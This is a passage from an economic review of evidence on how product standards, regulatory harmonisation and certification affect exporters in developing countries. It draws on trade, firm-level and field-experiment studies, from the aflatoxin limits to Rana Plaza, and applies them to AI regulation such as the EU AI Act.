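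Each harmonisation directive raised trade between the participating countries by about 32 percent. It also raised exports to the region from developed countries outside it by 34 percent, but reduced exports from outside developing countries by 16 percent. Chen and Mattoo suggest that firms in richer countries could save money by making one version of a product for the whole region, while firms in developing countries saved less this way and paid more to meet the stricter rule.

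The study tested this explanation by separating importers that already had strict rules from those that had to raise their standards. Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands changed little because the common EU rules tended to settle near theirs. Exports from non-EU developing countries to these three markets rose by 5 percent for each directive. Exports from non-EU developing countries to the countries that had to raise their standards fell by 22 percent, while those from non-EU developed countries rose by 27 percent. This pattern supports the view that the stricter requirements, rather than harmonisation itself, reduced developing countries' exports. Before the AI Act, EU countries had no comparable general law on AI, so for a foreign supplier they resemble the second group more than the first.

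Some mutual recognition agreements let any product that had passed the tests in one member country be sold throughout the region, and these raised exports from countries outside the region, particularly developing ones. Others had *rules of origin*, which reserve the benefit for products made in the member countries. Under these agreements, exports fell by 39 percent for developing countries outside the region and by 28 percent for developed ones. If the EU and the United States ever accept each other's AI certificates, suppliers elsewhere would have reason to care whether the agreement covers their products.

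Some of these estimates are too large to take literally. Agreements with rules of origin appear to multiply trade between their members more than tenfold. Chen and Mattoo attribute this to how little the members traded with each other beforehand. Their "developing" countries are the 14 largest exporters of manufactured goods outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the sample leaves out the poorest countries. In the journal version, *Regionalism in standards* (2008), they write more cautiously that harmonisation "may reduce" outsiders' exports, especially to markets that made their rules stricter.

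Disdier and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Baller, which found that when other regions harmonised standards for telecommunications equipment and medical devices, developed countries outside those regions benefited but developing countries outside them did not. The AI Act's high-risk duties will also apply to AI in many medical devices.

Developing countries could lose whether they joined a rich region's rules or stayed outside them. The choice may still matter, because the studies cover different countries and products, and neither compares what the same country would have earned by joining and by staying out.

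### Distance between rules

The average number of technical regulations an exporter must comply with to enter a foreign market has risen from two to nine over three decades, according to the World Bank's 2025 review. High-income markets typically have more than 12, and low-income markets fewer than four. The number matters less to an exporter that already follows similar rules at home, which helps to explain why the same rule costs some exporters more than others.

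*Regulatory distance* measures the difference between two countries' rules. It is 0 when their regulations are identical and 1 when they cover entirely different products or characteristics. In 2001 the average distance between the EU and low- and middle-income countries was above 0.9, while the distance between the EU and other high-income countries was 0.7. Distances have since narrowed for every income group, but fastest among rich countries. More exporting firms leave a market when its limits on pesticide residues in food differ more from those in their own country.

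One argument for copying a rich market's AI rules is that it would bring a country's own rules closer to that market's. However, firms that sell only at home would then pay compliance costs that only exporters paid before. If Kenya copied the AI Act and its neighbours did not, its rules would also become less like Uganda's. The fall in trade among Southern countries that Disdier and colleagues estimated may partly reflect this kind of divergence.

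Some exporters avoid markets with strict rules. Burundi sells most of its rubber to Peru, while Mexico sells mainly to China, the United States and the EU, which have stricter requirements. The World Bank finds that as rules tighten, rich countries buy more from other rich countries with similar rules, and poorer countries that cannot comply sell more to one another. It warns that if developing countries also add more rules, as they have begun to do, some exporters will run out of markets and close.

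The World Bank combined eight studies, published between 2008 and 2025, of how importers' rules affect exporters. Most found that the rules reduced developing countries' exports, and food safety rules had a larger effect on them than on rich countries' exports. Labelling requirements are a partial exception. They can raise developing countries' exports because labels assure distant buyers of a product's quality. The AI Act's disclosure rules are unlikely to have this effect, because knowing that they are talking to a machine does not help customers judge how well it works.

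Border refusals show how hard it is to prove compliance. The World Bank divides a country's share of all refused food and feed shipments by its share of imports. A country that supplies 1 percent of the EU's food imports but accounts for 3 percent of the refusals has a rate of 3. Between 2010 and 2022, low- and lower-middle-income countries had high rates in both the EU and the United States. These figures understate the problem because they leave out shipments that exporters expected to be refused and never sent. Software does not pass through customs, so a supplier that cannot prove its compliance is more likely to lose a contract than to be refused at a border, and no official statistic records those lost contracts.

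### The aflatoxin dispute

One food safety rule became a test of the gravity method. Aflatoxins are poisons that fungi produce in crops such as peanuts and maize, and some cause cancer. In the late 1990s the EU planned to replace its members' separate aflatoxin limits with a single strict one. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001) estimated how the existing limits had affected African exports between 1989 and 1998, and found that exports of edible peanuts and peanut oil were lower where limits were stricter. They then predicted that the new limit would cause a very large fall in African exports.

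Europe's aflatoxin limit took effect in 2002. It allowed two parts per billion of aflatoxin B1, the most toxic kind, compared with about ten under the international standard. In *Aflatoxin Redux* (2010), Xiong and Beghin tested whether the limit had reduced African exports as predicted. They extended the original data to 2006, covering three peanut products that nine African countries sold to 14 European ones, and found no significant effect with any of four statistical methods. They reached the same conclusion in the journal version, *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (2012).

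They criticised the earlier method on two points. First, Otsuki and colleagues knew each European country's limit for only one year and had to assume that it applied throughout the decade. Second, if Germany had a strict limit and bought few African peanuts, no statistical method could separate the effect of the limit from that of anything else lasting about Germany, such as its consumers' tastes. The 2002 change made it possible to compare each importer before and after. It tightened most national limits, which had ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion, but loosened those that had been set at 1.

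Otsuki and colleagues also left out all cases in which a pair of countries traded nothing, which made up 88 percent of the possible flows in edible peanuts. Leaving them out can bias the estimate and removes any sign that a rule drives exporters out of a market or keeps them from entering it.

Xiong and Beghin offer two explanations for their result. One is that European consumers might value safer peanuts enough to offset the cost of producing them. The other, which they consider more likely, is that African farmers had too few exportable peanuts for the limit to matter much. Some inspected African shipments exceeded even the looser international limit, so the stricter European limit made no difference to them. An AI law might similarly have little effect on exports from a country whose firms lack skilled staff or reliable electricity.

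Their finding of no significant effect also has weaknesses. With so few non-zero trade flows, a moderate loss could be hard to detect. They measured each African country's supply mainly by its total peanut exports, which the EU's limit could itself have reduced. Part of any damage might then look like a shortage of supply, although they used separate data on food supply as a check. They also had to assume that the old national limits stayed the same from 1989 to 2001. Still, a forecast based on differences between countries failed when the rule changed. Forecasts of how AI laws will affect exports deserve similar caution if they compare countries that have such laws with countries that do not.

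### Reverse causation and crude measures

Changes in trade can also lead governments to change their rules. The World Bank reports that countries often tighten technical regulations after a surge in imports, sometimes to protect local producers. If imports then fall back to their usual level, economists may blame the regulation for a decline that would have happened anyway. The opposite bias arises if governments harmonise rules with partners whose trade is already growing fast, because economists may credit harmonisation for some of that growth. Including a constant for each pair of countries in the analysis does not remove these biases, because the constants account only for factors that stay the same over time.

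Chen and Mattoo checked whether countries were more likely to agree on standards when trade between them was already growing quickly, and found the opposite. They corrected for this with an *instrumental variable*, which is something that influences whether countries adopt a rule but affects their trade in no other way. The correction slightly raised the estimated gain for participating countries. However, the variable they used was past trade growth, a doubtful choice because it may well affect current trade directly. Their checks also treat all outside countries as one group, so they do not test the finding that developing countries lost.

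Schmidt and Steingress offer stronger evidence of cause and effect. They show that trade in products with harmonised standards was not already on a different path before the standards were released. They also look separately at European Standards, which are set supranationally, so firms in any one country have less influence over them. Using neighbouring countries' adoption of a standard as an instrumental variable gives much the same estimate as their main method. The causal evidence is therefore best for voluntary standards in mostly rich countries, and weaker for the compulsory rules and poorer exporters that matter most here.

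Many of the measures are also crude. Disdier and colleagues recorded whether an agreement had a harmonisation clause, and assumed that every such clause limits Southern producers' choices, however loosely it is worded. The EU's agreement with Morocco, for example, commits the parties only to "cooperate in developing" the use of European rules. If Morocco never acted on that promise, the clause could hardly have raised its exporters' costs. Chen and Mattoo assumed that every directive has the same effect, so a rule on lifts counts as much as a rule on toys. Xiong and Beghin had a better measure, because a limit in parts per billion shows how strict a rule is.

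AI laws have no natural scale of strictness. A variable set to 1 for every country with an AI law would not distinguish South Korea's law from the EU's, or an unenforced law from one with an active regulator.

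## Firm records and surveys

A country's total exports can hold steady while its small exporters stop exporting and its large ones expand. To see which firms gain and which drop out, economists use customs declarations, surveys of firms, and panels, which follow the same firms for several years. Most of these studies look at what happens when a firm chooses to get a certificate or a foreign market tightens a rule that exporters have to meet. Very few look at what happens when a government makes a standard compulsory for every firm in the country.

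### Firms that chose a certificate

The World Bank's 2025 report on standards counts 48 results from 28 studies of firms that adopted standards, mostly ISO 9000, ISO 14001 (for environmental management) and labels such as Fairtrade. Some studies cover several standards or outcomes, so they have more than one result.

| Outcome | Positive | Not significant | Negative | Share using an econometric framework |
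|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 12 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| Profit growth | 13 | 1 | 2 | 69% |
| Employment growth | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Wages | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Productivity | 7 | 1 | 1 | 89% |
| Exports | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |

Only four of the six export results come from an econometric framework, a statistical model meant to separate the effect of the standard from other influences.

The World Bank's *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms’ Performance*, the review behind the table, describes the six export studies. Certified firms exported more in Argentina, in Spain's food industry and in a sample of 89 low- and middle-income and transition countries. In Ecuador, certification helped firms start exporting but did not increase how much they exported. The review counts the Ecuador result as positive because it classifies mixed findings by their main conclusion. Two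 studies, of Peruvian asparagus exporters and of electronics firms in Canada and the United States, found no significant effect.

A count like this gives a tiny gain the same weight as a large one. It may also be too favourable, because journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, a bias noted in the review. Higher sales do not always mean higher profits. The Spanish firms sold more after certification but earned no more, probably because compliance costs offset the extra revenue. In Uganda, one combination of coffee labels raised farmers' incomes, while another lowered them because the higher price did not make up for smaller harvests.

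Estimated productivity gains from certification vary widely. The World Bank cites gains of 2.4 to 17.6 percent in Central America and about 4.5 percent in China. In Colombia, certified manufacturers' labour productivity rose by 12 percent. The review's largest figures come from Sub-Saharan Africa, where certified firms were 75 percent more productive in manufacturing and 50 percent more productive in services. The services figure is the closest to the exports at stake with AI, but also one of the hardest to believe. A management certificate is unlikely to make workers 50 percent more productive, and much of the gap probably existed before the firms were certified.

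### Better firms seek certificates

Almost every study of voluntary certificates faces the problem of *self-selection*, because firms that choose to get certified may already export more than those that don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that certified firms export $400,000 a year on average and uncertified firms export $100,000. The certificate appears to add $300,000. But if the first group exported $350,000 and the second $80,000 before anyone was certified, their exports grew by $50,000 and $20,000 respectively. The certificate can then explain at most the $30,000 difference in growth.

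Comparing growth removes any advantage that certified firms always had, but it does not help if firms get certified because they are about to expand. For example, a company might seek ISO 9001 certification after a German customer has promised it a contract. Its exports would then rise after certification, and the increase would look like an effect of the certificate even though the company had largely won the sale already. Only a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets certified, removes this problem entirely, and the World Bank's review found no such trials.

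Levine and Toffel, whose study the review describes, matched certified manufacturers in California with similar uncertified ones. Employment grew about 10 percentage points more at the certified firms, and payrolls grew 17.7 percent more. But the certified firms were already more productive than average before they adopted the standard, so the review does not count the study as evidence that certification raises productivity.

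The best-known study of a developing country, *ISO Standards* by Volpe Martincus, Castresana and Castagnino (2010), used firm-level data from Argentina for 1998 to 2006. It found that certified firms exported more, mainly because they sold to more countries. That fits the signalling theory, since a certificate should matter most to a buyer who has never dealt with the firm. Certified firms' exports also grew faster, so the result does not simply reflect their having been larger to begin with. But the firms that sought certificates may have been those already planning to enter new markets. A related paper by Castagnino, *International Quality Standards and Export Performance*, found that certified small and medium-sized exporters did relatively well abroad. That is encouraging for small firms, though it covers only those that had already managed to export.

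The evidence from Ecuador is less encouraging. *The Impact of ISO 14001 Environmental Standards on Exports* found that certification raised a firm's chance of becoming an exporter by 0.31 percentage points, a 4 percent increase from a base of just under 8 percent. Large firms accounted for most of the gain, and the study found no effect on the level or growth of exports.

In World Bank survey data, firms with a voluntary international certificate sell more than other firms, and the gap is widest in poorer countries. The comparison adjusts for each firm's employment, capital intensity and sector but, like the simplest studies, not for how well the firm is managed. Well-run firms are more likely both to win customers and to pass an audit, so management may explain part of the gap.

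### What compliance costs

The break-even example above is based on a figure of about $425,000 from Maskus, Otsuki and Wilson (2005), *The cost of compliance with product standards for firms in developing countries*. They used a World Bank survey of firms in 16 developing countries that faced rules set by major importing countries. They put this average fixed cost at about 4.7 percent of value added (a firm's sales minus what it pays for materials and other inputs), which implies that a typical firm had value added of around $9 million a year. The average therefore describes fairly large companies. A software firm with ten employees could not spend that much, and would either find a cheaper way to comply or stay out of the market.

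The regressions behind the estimate used at most 159 responses, because many firms did not answer the questions about compliance. The journal version, *Do foreign product standards matter?* (2013), gives the 4.7 percent as a share of annual variable costs instead of value added. The overview of the World Bank's 2025 report gives $425,000 as the most that compliance can cost, but that figure is an average, so some firms paid more.

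Maskus and colleagues also found that compliance raises the cost of each unit a firm produces because complying takes extra labour and capital. Each 1 percent increase in compliance investment raised variable production costs by 0.06 to 0.13 percent. If that relationship holds for large changes, doubling the investment would raise variable costs by about 4 to 9 percent.

Audit fees are usually much smaller than these sums. The table shows some of the costs that the World Bank reports.

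| Requirement | Who pays | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| ISO certification, including implementation | Firms in Ethiopia | $700 to $5,000 |
| ISO 14001 certification | Firms in Germany | About $3,000 for small firms, up to $11,500 for larger ones |
| Audits for a voluntary sustainability standard | Farming businesses in East Africa | $2,000 to $15,000 |
| 15 sustainability standards and labels that foreign buyers require | A textile manufacturer in Pakistan | About $75,000 a year |
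| EU Medical Device Regulation | Surgical-instrument makers in Pakistan | Up to €200,000 in the first year |

The fee is no higher in Ethiopia than in Germany, but it is a larger burden for a firm with lower sales. Firms in poorer countries also spend relatively more on consultants, equipment and shipping. The Pakistani textile manufacturer pays so much because many of its 15 standards overlap but require separate audits. An outsourcing company could face the same problem if each foreign client wanted its own AI audit.

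The shortage of auditors described earlier adds delay as well as expense. Lebanon has few laboratories with EU accreditation, so exporters often send samples abroad, which costs $500 to $1,000 per product before transport. In a survey, 22 Ethiopian firms seeking certification for compulsory domestic standards described the process as complex, slow and expensive. Only about 6 percent of small and medium-sized food processors in East Africa have adopted stringent international safety or quality standards, although most follow good practice in hygiene and management. Many of them may run safe plants but lack the money to prove it.

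How much of this applies to AI depends on the product. The EU's AI Act lets providers of hiring and credit tools assess their own compliance, so a lack of local auditors would not stop a Kenyan company from selling such tools there. A company that sells AI for medical devices would usually need an outside assessor, and its costs are likely to be closer to those of the Pakistani instrument makers.

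### Who drops out when a market tightens its rules

Studies of foreign rules largely avoid the self-selection problem, since the exporting firm does not decide when the rule changes. Fernandes, Ferro and Wilson (2015), in *Product Standards and Firms’ Export Decisions*, combined customs records of all exporting firms in 42 developing countries with the pesticide limits that 63 importing countries set for 243 farm and food products between 2006 and 2012. For each product they calculated how much stricter the importing country was than the exporter's own country:

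relative strictness = average over all pesticides of (home limit − foreign limit) ÷ (loosest limit anywhere − strictest limit anywhere)

Suppose Peru allows 5 parts per million of a pesticide on grapes, Japan allows 1, and limits around the world range from 1 to 6. The relative strictness for that pesticide is (5 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 0.8. A value of 0 means the two countries have the same limit, and a negative value means the exporting country is stricter.

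They then compared each firm with itself by including a constant for every combination of firm, product and destination. If a Peruvian firm sold fewer grapes to Japan after Japan tightened its limits, the firm's lasting qualities, such as good management, could not explain the change. Stricter foreign limits made firms less likely to enter a market or export to it, and firms that kept exporting sold less there. Prices did not change significantly, so there was no sign that buyers paid more for safer food. Firms were also more likely to leave the market, but this result appeared only after the study accounted for firm size. Stricter limits hurt small exporters more than large ones, in both entry and exit. For entry and exit, the method gives the direction of the effects but not a reliable size. The journal version, *Product Standards and Firms’ Export Decisions* (2019), covers 80 importing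 countries and again finds less entry and more exit.

Two details suggest that a lack of information is part of the obstacle. Large firms had no particular advantage when they added a new product in a country they already sold to, perhaps because small firms already selling there had also learned how the local rules worked. Stricter limits also discouraged firms less from entering a market where others from their own country already sold the same product, though that result was only marginally significant. Software firms might similarly learn from a local competitor that has already satisfied a European client.

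The study also bears on whether governments should copy foreign rules, because relative strictness falls when the exporter's own government tightens its limits. In one check, Fernandes and colleagues added a constant for each product in each importing country and year. These constants account for the importing country's limits, so the remaining variation comes from the exporting countries' limits. The conclusions held, which suggests that firms do better abroad after their own country's rules become stricter. This is some of the best evidence for alignment, but it has gaps. It rests mainly on exporting countries that set their own limits, because the many that follow the international food standards all change together. A government that tightens its limits may also be building laboratories. And customs records leave out farmers who sell only at home, who have to meet the stricter limits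 too.

Small exporters in a rich country suffer as well. In *Product Standards and Margins of Trade*, Fontagné, Orefice and colleagues (2013) studied French exports outside the EU from 1995 to 2005, focusing on food safety and animal and plant health rules that the EU had formally complained about at the World Trade Organization. A French firm facing such a rule was about 2 percent less likely to export the product to that market and about 2 percentage points more likely to leave the market. Export sales fell by 22 percent for the median firm, but by much less for large ones. The remaining exporters charged higher prices, which Fontagné and colleagues attribute partly to weaker competition.

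The 22 percent fall depends heavily on the method. It comes from a version that accounts for firm size and each market's importance to French exporters. The simplest version shows a fall of about 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results also describe unusually burdensome rules rather than typical ones, because the study covers rules that governments complained about, and governments complain about the rules that hurt their exporters most. Fontagné and colleagues use an instrumental variable to check for reverse causation.

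Stricter foreign standards can prompt producers to upgrade, as they did in Senegal, according to a 2009 study by Maertens and Swinnen that Fernandes and colleagues cite. Support from a buyer can help. In Colombia, coffee farmers in a Nespresso programme invest an extra $297 per hectare and pay an extra $0.11 per kilogram in running costs, but their gross earnings are 10 percent higher than those of farmers outside it. The programme also provides technical assistance and long-term purchasing, which a law alone would not. In Costa Rica, wages rose in certified sectors, but falling wages elsewhere offset the gains.

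### From volunteers to a mandate

Even a perfect estimate of what certified firms gained would not show what a mandate would do. Suppose a country has 100 firms, and 20 hold a certificate that raises each one's profit by $50,000 a year. The other 80 have turned it down because it would lower each one's profit by $20,000 a year. A study of the 20 certified firms would correctly report a gain of $50,000 per firm. If the government made the certificate compulsory, those 20 would gain nothing new, and the other 80 would lose a total of $1.6 million a year.

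Some uncertified firms would profit from a certificate but cannot borrow the money for it or find an auditor. A mandate might push them to get one, but cheaper credit or more auditors would do the same without forcing other firms to comply.

The gain to each firm may also shrink as more firms get certified. The World Bank's review describes a study by Benner and Veloso, in which firms that adopted ISO 9000 early improved their financial results, while late adopters benefited less because they no longer stood out. American manufacturers likewise gained from adopting ISO 14001 before their rivals. A compulsory AI certificate would put every firm in the position of a late adopter. The country's reputation might improve enough to make up for this, but studies that compare certified firms with uncertified ones cannot measure a benefit that both groups receive.

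Chile offers more direct evidence on compulsory rules. Macedoni and Weinberger, whose study the World Bank cites, found that stricter technical regulations raised average quality there mainly by shifting sales from low-quality firms to better ones. Few firms improved much themselves. The regulations also lowered firms' chances of survival by 40 percent, and the net effect on the country varied greatly by industry. The models of shared reputation predict some closures, but rules can also protect a dominant firm. The World Bank gives the example of Nigeria's cement standards, which limited competition and benefited the dominant producer, Dangote.

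The World Bank still considers compulsory standards appropriate where poor quality threatens health, safety or the environment. Much of the case for AI rules rests on similar grounds, and a government might reasonably accept some business closures to protect people from unsafe medical software. To increase exports, the World Bank advises governments to help firms improve rather than require improvement by law. China, South Korea, Singapore and the OECD countries have all used measures such as vouchers, grants and subsidised loans for certification.

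## Field experiments and sudden changes in requirements

No experiment has assigned certificates at random, but economists have randomly chosen which workshops receive export orders, which villages get a buyer who pays for quality, and which factories' foreign customers enforce a safety law. They have also studied the effects of a disaster that suddenly changed what foreign buyers demanded. These studies concern rugs, maize and clothing rather than AI, but they offer better evidence of cause and effect than surveys do, because firms that choose to get certified are often doing better already.

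### What chance and surprise can show

Suppose 200 small firms want to export, and a researcher picks 100 of them by lot to receive an order from abroad. The two groups will have roughly the same share of well-managed firms, and they will also be alike in ways that no survey measures, such as how ambitious the owners are. If the chosen firms' profits are much higher than the others' a year later, the order is almost certainly the reason. Statistical adjustments to survey data are less reliable because they remove only measured differences.

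Some winners will turn the order down, and they may be the weaker firms. Researchers therefore compare all the firms that received an offer with all those that did not, which gives the *intent-to-treat* effect. If the offer raised average profits by 12 percent and 60 percent of the firms accepted it, the effect on the firms that accepted is 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 percent, provided the offer had no effect on those that refused.

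An unexpected new requirement can sometimes substitute for random assignment, because factory owners did not choose it and could not prepare for it. But such an event usually affects a whole industry at once, so the researcher has to find workers or firms that it did not affect and assume that both groups would otherwise have developed alike. The results can depend heavily on the choice of comparison group, as they did in Bangladesh.

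### Export orders for Egyptian rug makers

Atkin, Khandelwal and Osman (2017), in *Exporting and Firm Performance*, ran a trial in Fowa, an Egyptian town with hundreds of small weaving workshops. A typical firm was just its owner, who earned about $100 a month from rugs. Aid to Artisans, an American charity, helped a local dealer, Hamis Carpets, find customers in rich countries. The researchers then chose 74 of 219 firms by lot, and Hamis offered each an export order for 110 square metres of rugs, about 11 weeks of work. Hamis could drop firms that delivered late or wove badly and place further orders with the rest. It could not buy from the 145 firms not chosen.

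Profits were 16 to 26 percent higher among the firms that received an offer. Only 47 of the 74 accepted, so the effect on firms that took the orders was larger. On the most direct measure, the offer raised profits by 26 percent. Dividing this by the share that accepted (64 percent) gives about 41 percent, close to the 42 percent that Atkin and colleagues estimate. For comparison, they cite a review in which business training raised small firms' profits significantly in only two of nine studies.

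Firms with more orders can be expected to earn more, so the researchers also looked at how the firms changed. The firms with offers sold their rugs for 43 percent more per square metre but wove 26 percent fewer square metres, because foreign customers wanted finer rugs that take longer to make. Output per hour fell by 24 percent. These figures are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which only approximate percentages when they are large, and the exact rise in price is about 54 percent. A master weaver scored the rugs from 1 to 5 on 11 points, such as whether the corners were straight and whether the rug lay flat. Firms with offers scored 0.79 points higher on average.

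Atkin and colleagues tested whether the firms with export offers had learned to make better rugs or had only found customers who would pay for better ones. They rented a workshop and paid every firm to weave the same Egyptian-market rug with the same thread on the same loom. The firms that had received export offers made better rugs without taking longer, so they had learned something. Their quality had improved most on the points that Hamis discussed with them on its visits. They had not paid for the advice or spent money or time on upgrading. The foreign customers therefore gave the firms a reason to improve and, through Hamis, some of the knowledge they needed.

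Firms were much more likely to accept a larger order. At first Hamis could offer only 10 to 20 square metres at a time, and 14 of 39 firms accepted. The others did not want to risk their relationships with existing dealers for so little work. When Hamis could offer the full order at once, 32 of 35 accepted. A small software company might likewise refuse to rebuild its testing and records for a European client that offers only a short pilot project.

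Good customers were also hard to find. Aid to Artisans and Hamis needed more than two years to secure regular orders, and got them for only one of Fowa's four types of rug. Atkin and colleagues did not test whether the programme was worth its cost, and they warn that readers can learn little from their results about large firms that make complex products. They also could not separate the effect of exporting from that of selling to any demanding customer, so a government or large local bank that insists on well-tested software might teach its suppliers as much as a foreign client would.

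### Training and a paying buyer in Uganda

Maize quality was poor in western Uganda when Bold, Ghisolfi and colleagues began the four experiments reported in *Market Access and Quality Upgrading* (2021). Waste and defective grain made up 26 percent of the weight of the bags they tested. Dirty, damp maize is also more likely to contain aflatoxin, the poison that the European peanut limits restrict. Traders could have seen much of the problem, since a quick look at the maize on the farm predicted the laboratory results fairly well.

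One experiment tested whether better maize earned a higher price. The researchers randomly chose 49 of 99 households and gave them free help drying, winnowing and sorting their crop. Their bags had almost no defects on average, while the others' bags averaged 2.5 of ten possible defects. Traders paid both groups the same. The estimate is precise enough to rule out a premium of more than about 3 percent, so a farmer who had paid for this work would have lost money on it that season.

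In another experiment, the researchers randomly chose 12 of 20 villages and sent them a buyer, a Ugandan company that milled maize and sold high-quality flour in Kampala. For four seasons the company offered a premium of about 15 percent over village prices, and its agents turned away bags that were damp or contained waste. It also trained farmers on a demonstration plot. About one household in five sold to the company in the first season, and 65 percent did so in the fourth. Farmers in these villages harvested 15 percent more per acre than those in the other eight, and their average price was 11 percent higher. Their profits rose by 36 percent if family labour is counted as free, though this estimate was only marginally significant. The increase was larger, at 80 percent, if family labour is valued at the market wage, because farmers had replaced some of it with hired workers.

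A premium of 15 percent was within what a business could afford. To get maize of the second-best grade, a miller would have to throw away 20.4 percent of the ordinary maize on sale, but only 0.8 percent of the maize the company bought. The miller pays the same for usable grain in both cases when

ordinary price ÷ (1 − 0.204) = premium price ÷ (1 − 0.008)

which makes the premium price 24.6 percent higher than the ordinary one. The calculation leaves out the cost of keeping agents in every village.

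The researchers tested the training on its own in 18 villages in a neighbouring district. Farmers who received it winnowed more of their maize, but their prices, yields and profits did not change significantly over three seasons. No village got a buyer without training, so the effect of a buyer alone is unknown.

In their published article, Bold, Ghisolfi and colleagues (2022) estimated that yields rose by 14 percent. McWay, Nchare and Sun, in *Market access and quality upgrading*, reproduced the article's results from the original data, which makes a mistake in the analysis less likely. The reproduction does not show that the same programme would succeed elsewhere. The evidence comes from a small number of villages, and farmers in a poor district may have had unusually large room for improvement.

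### Paying customers before better products

In both countries, producers improved after gaining a customer who would pay for better goods. The free help in Uganda raised quality without such a customer, as a domestic law might if no foreign buyer were paying attention, but the farmers earned nothing extra. This should caution governments that expect strict rules alone to attract foreign customers.

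The comparison is limited because the free help reached 49 households for one season, whereas a law covers every producer for years. Bold and colleagues accept that traders might pay more to a farmer who sold good maize repeatedly. Models of shared reputation predict that a whole country's reputation could improve in a similar way, but an experiment on a few dozen households could not detect that.

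Buyers and producers may also be waiting for each other. A miller has no reason to send agents to villages where nearly all the maize is bad, and farmers have no reason to improve it until someone pays for better maize. In Uganda the researchers solved this problem by recruiting the buyer themselves. A country that wants to export AI services cannot count on anyone recruiting buyers for it, and a law or a certificate might be the signal that attracts the first foreign clients. Neither trial tested this.

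Nespresso's programme for Colombian coffee farmers combined a standard with technical help and a lasting buyer, which seem to have mattered in Egypt and Uganda too. Macchiavello and Miquel-Florensa (2019), whose study Bold and colleagues describe, compared eligible farmers with others over time and found that eligible farmers improved their quality and received higher prices. These gains help to explain why farmers accepted the programme's extra costs. Nespresso did not choose farmers by lottery, so the study depends on the assumption that the two groups would have followed the same path without the programme.

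Customers can also enforce a standard by threatening to order less. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019) compared factories that barely failed the clothing company Gap's supplier audits with factories that barely passed. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the grade. Failing improved compliance with Gap's labour code only when it came with a threat of fewer orders.

### Bangladesh after Rana Plaza

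In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom worked in its garment factories. Strict requirements then came suddenly to this poor country's main export industry, largely because of its foreign buyers. Under intense pressure, these buyers set up two inspection schemes for their suppliers. European companies led the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, which legally bound its members, and American companies formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, with looser commitments. The government also raised the minimum wage for the least skilled garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka a month.

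Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, used six rounds of Bangladesh's labour force survey to estimate the combined effect on workers. Their method, a *triple difference*, compared garment workers with other workers, before and after the collapse, in the four districts with nearly all the export factories and in the rest of the country. The table illustrates this with invented figures for wage growth.

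| | Garment workers | Other workers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four export districts | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| Other districts | 15% | 17% | −2 points |

In this example, the estimated effect is 8 − (−2) = 10 percentage points. Comparing garment workers with other workers removes anything that affected everyone in a district, and comparing with other districts shows how garment wages would have changed without foreign scrutiny.

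Bossavie and colleagues found that wages rose by about 10 percent and working conditions improved by 0.80 standard deviations. If conditions across jobs followed a bell curve, this improvement would move an average job above 79 percent of the others. According to Nagashima (2024), in *Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector*, their measure of conditions combines factors such as sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, injuries and harassment. Nagashima adds that economists might have expected wages to fall, since safer jobs need less extra pay to attract workers. But if a few large employers had been holding wages down, they could afford to improve conditions without cutting pay.

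The result on wages is less certain than the one on conditions. In an earlier working paper, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) compared garment workers with workers in other industries where wages and conditions had previously moved in parallel with those in the garment industry. By that comparison, women's wages were about 20 percent lower three years after the collapse. Conditions improved with either method. The published result supersedes the earlier one, but the large difference between them shows that the wage estimate depends heavily on the choice of comparison group. The minimum wage also rose when the inspections began, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the safety requirements on pay.

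Some factories did not survive. The Accord and the Alliance helped somewhat with finance, but factories paid for most of the repairs themselves while buyers pressed them for lower prices. They were much worse off than the Ugandan farmers, whose buyer paid a premium for the quality it demanded. The 2020 paper reports that the number of factories registered with the industry's trade association fell noticeably, while total garment employment did not, which suggests that work moved from smaller factories to larger ones. Some factories may also have left the register and continued as subcontractors, since unregistered subcontractors made up 54 percent of all garment factories in 2015, by one estimate.

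Grier, Mahmood and Powell (2023), in *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff*, reach a much bleaker estimate. They find that the response to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33.3 percent fewer garment factories by 2016 and 28.3 percent fewer garment workers by 2017. To estimate what would have happened without the disaster, they used a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of comparison cases that closely tracked Bangladesh's industry before 2013.

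This does not necessarily contradict the steady employment in the 2020 paper. Grier and colleagues measure the gap between actual employment and their estimate of what it would have been without the activism. If the industry had four million workers in 2017, their estimate implies that it would otherwise have had about 5.6 million. Garment employment had grown by 15.5 percent a year on average since the early 1980s, so even a modest slowdown would open a large gap within four years. But growth in an industry that size was likely to slow anyway, and the estimated effect of the activism includes any slowdown that the synthetic control fails to predict.

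It would be a serious loss if jobs never appeared. *Policy solutions to improve working conditions in export manufacturing* (Heath 2024) cites research by Heath and Mobarak on villages near garment factories. After women in a village began garment work, an eight-year-old girl there was 13 percentage points more likely to be in school than a similar girl in a village without such jobs nearby.

Bangladesh's exports held up better than its number of factories. In *The effects of the Rana Plaza collapse on the sourcing choices of French importers*, Koenig and Poncet (2022) used monthly customs records for individual French companies and found that French textile imports from Bangladesh kept rising after the collapse. The retailers that had bought from Rana Plaza's factories did not cut their total imports. However, according to the Paris School of Economics' summary, *The effect of the Rana Plaza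 collapse on multinational firms imports* (2021), these retailers bought relatively less from Bangladesh and relatively more from Portugal, Morocco and Turkey, which are closer to France geographically and in their norms.

After the disaster, companies whose own reputations were at risk moved some of their orders to countries they considered safer, while others kept buying. The disaster therefore did not hurt every Bangladeshi exporter's sales, whereas China's dairy scandal hurt even firms with clean products. If foreign clients of AI services behave the same way, strict domestic rules would matter most to well-known companies that fear a scandal, and much less to clients that mainly want a low price. The study covers only one importing country, France, and cannot show whether the reforms themselves helped keep French buyers in Bangladesh.

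### Enforcing a safety law by lottery

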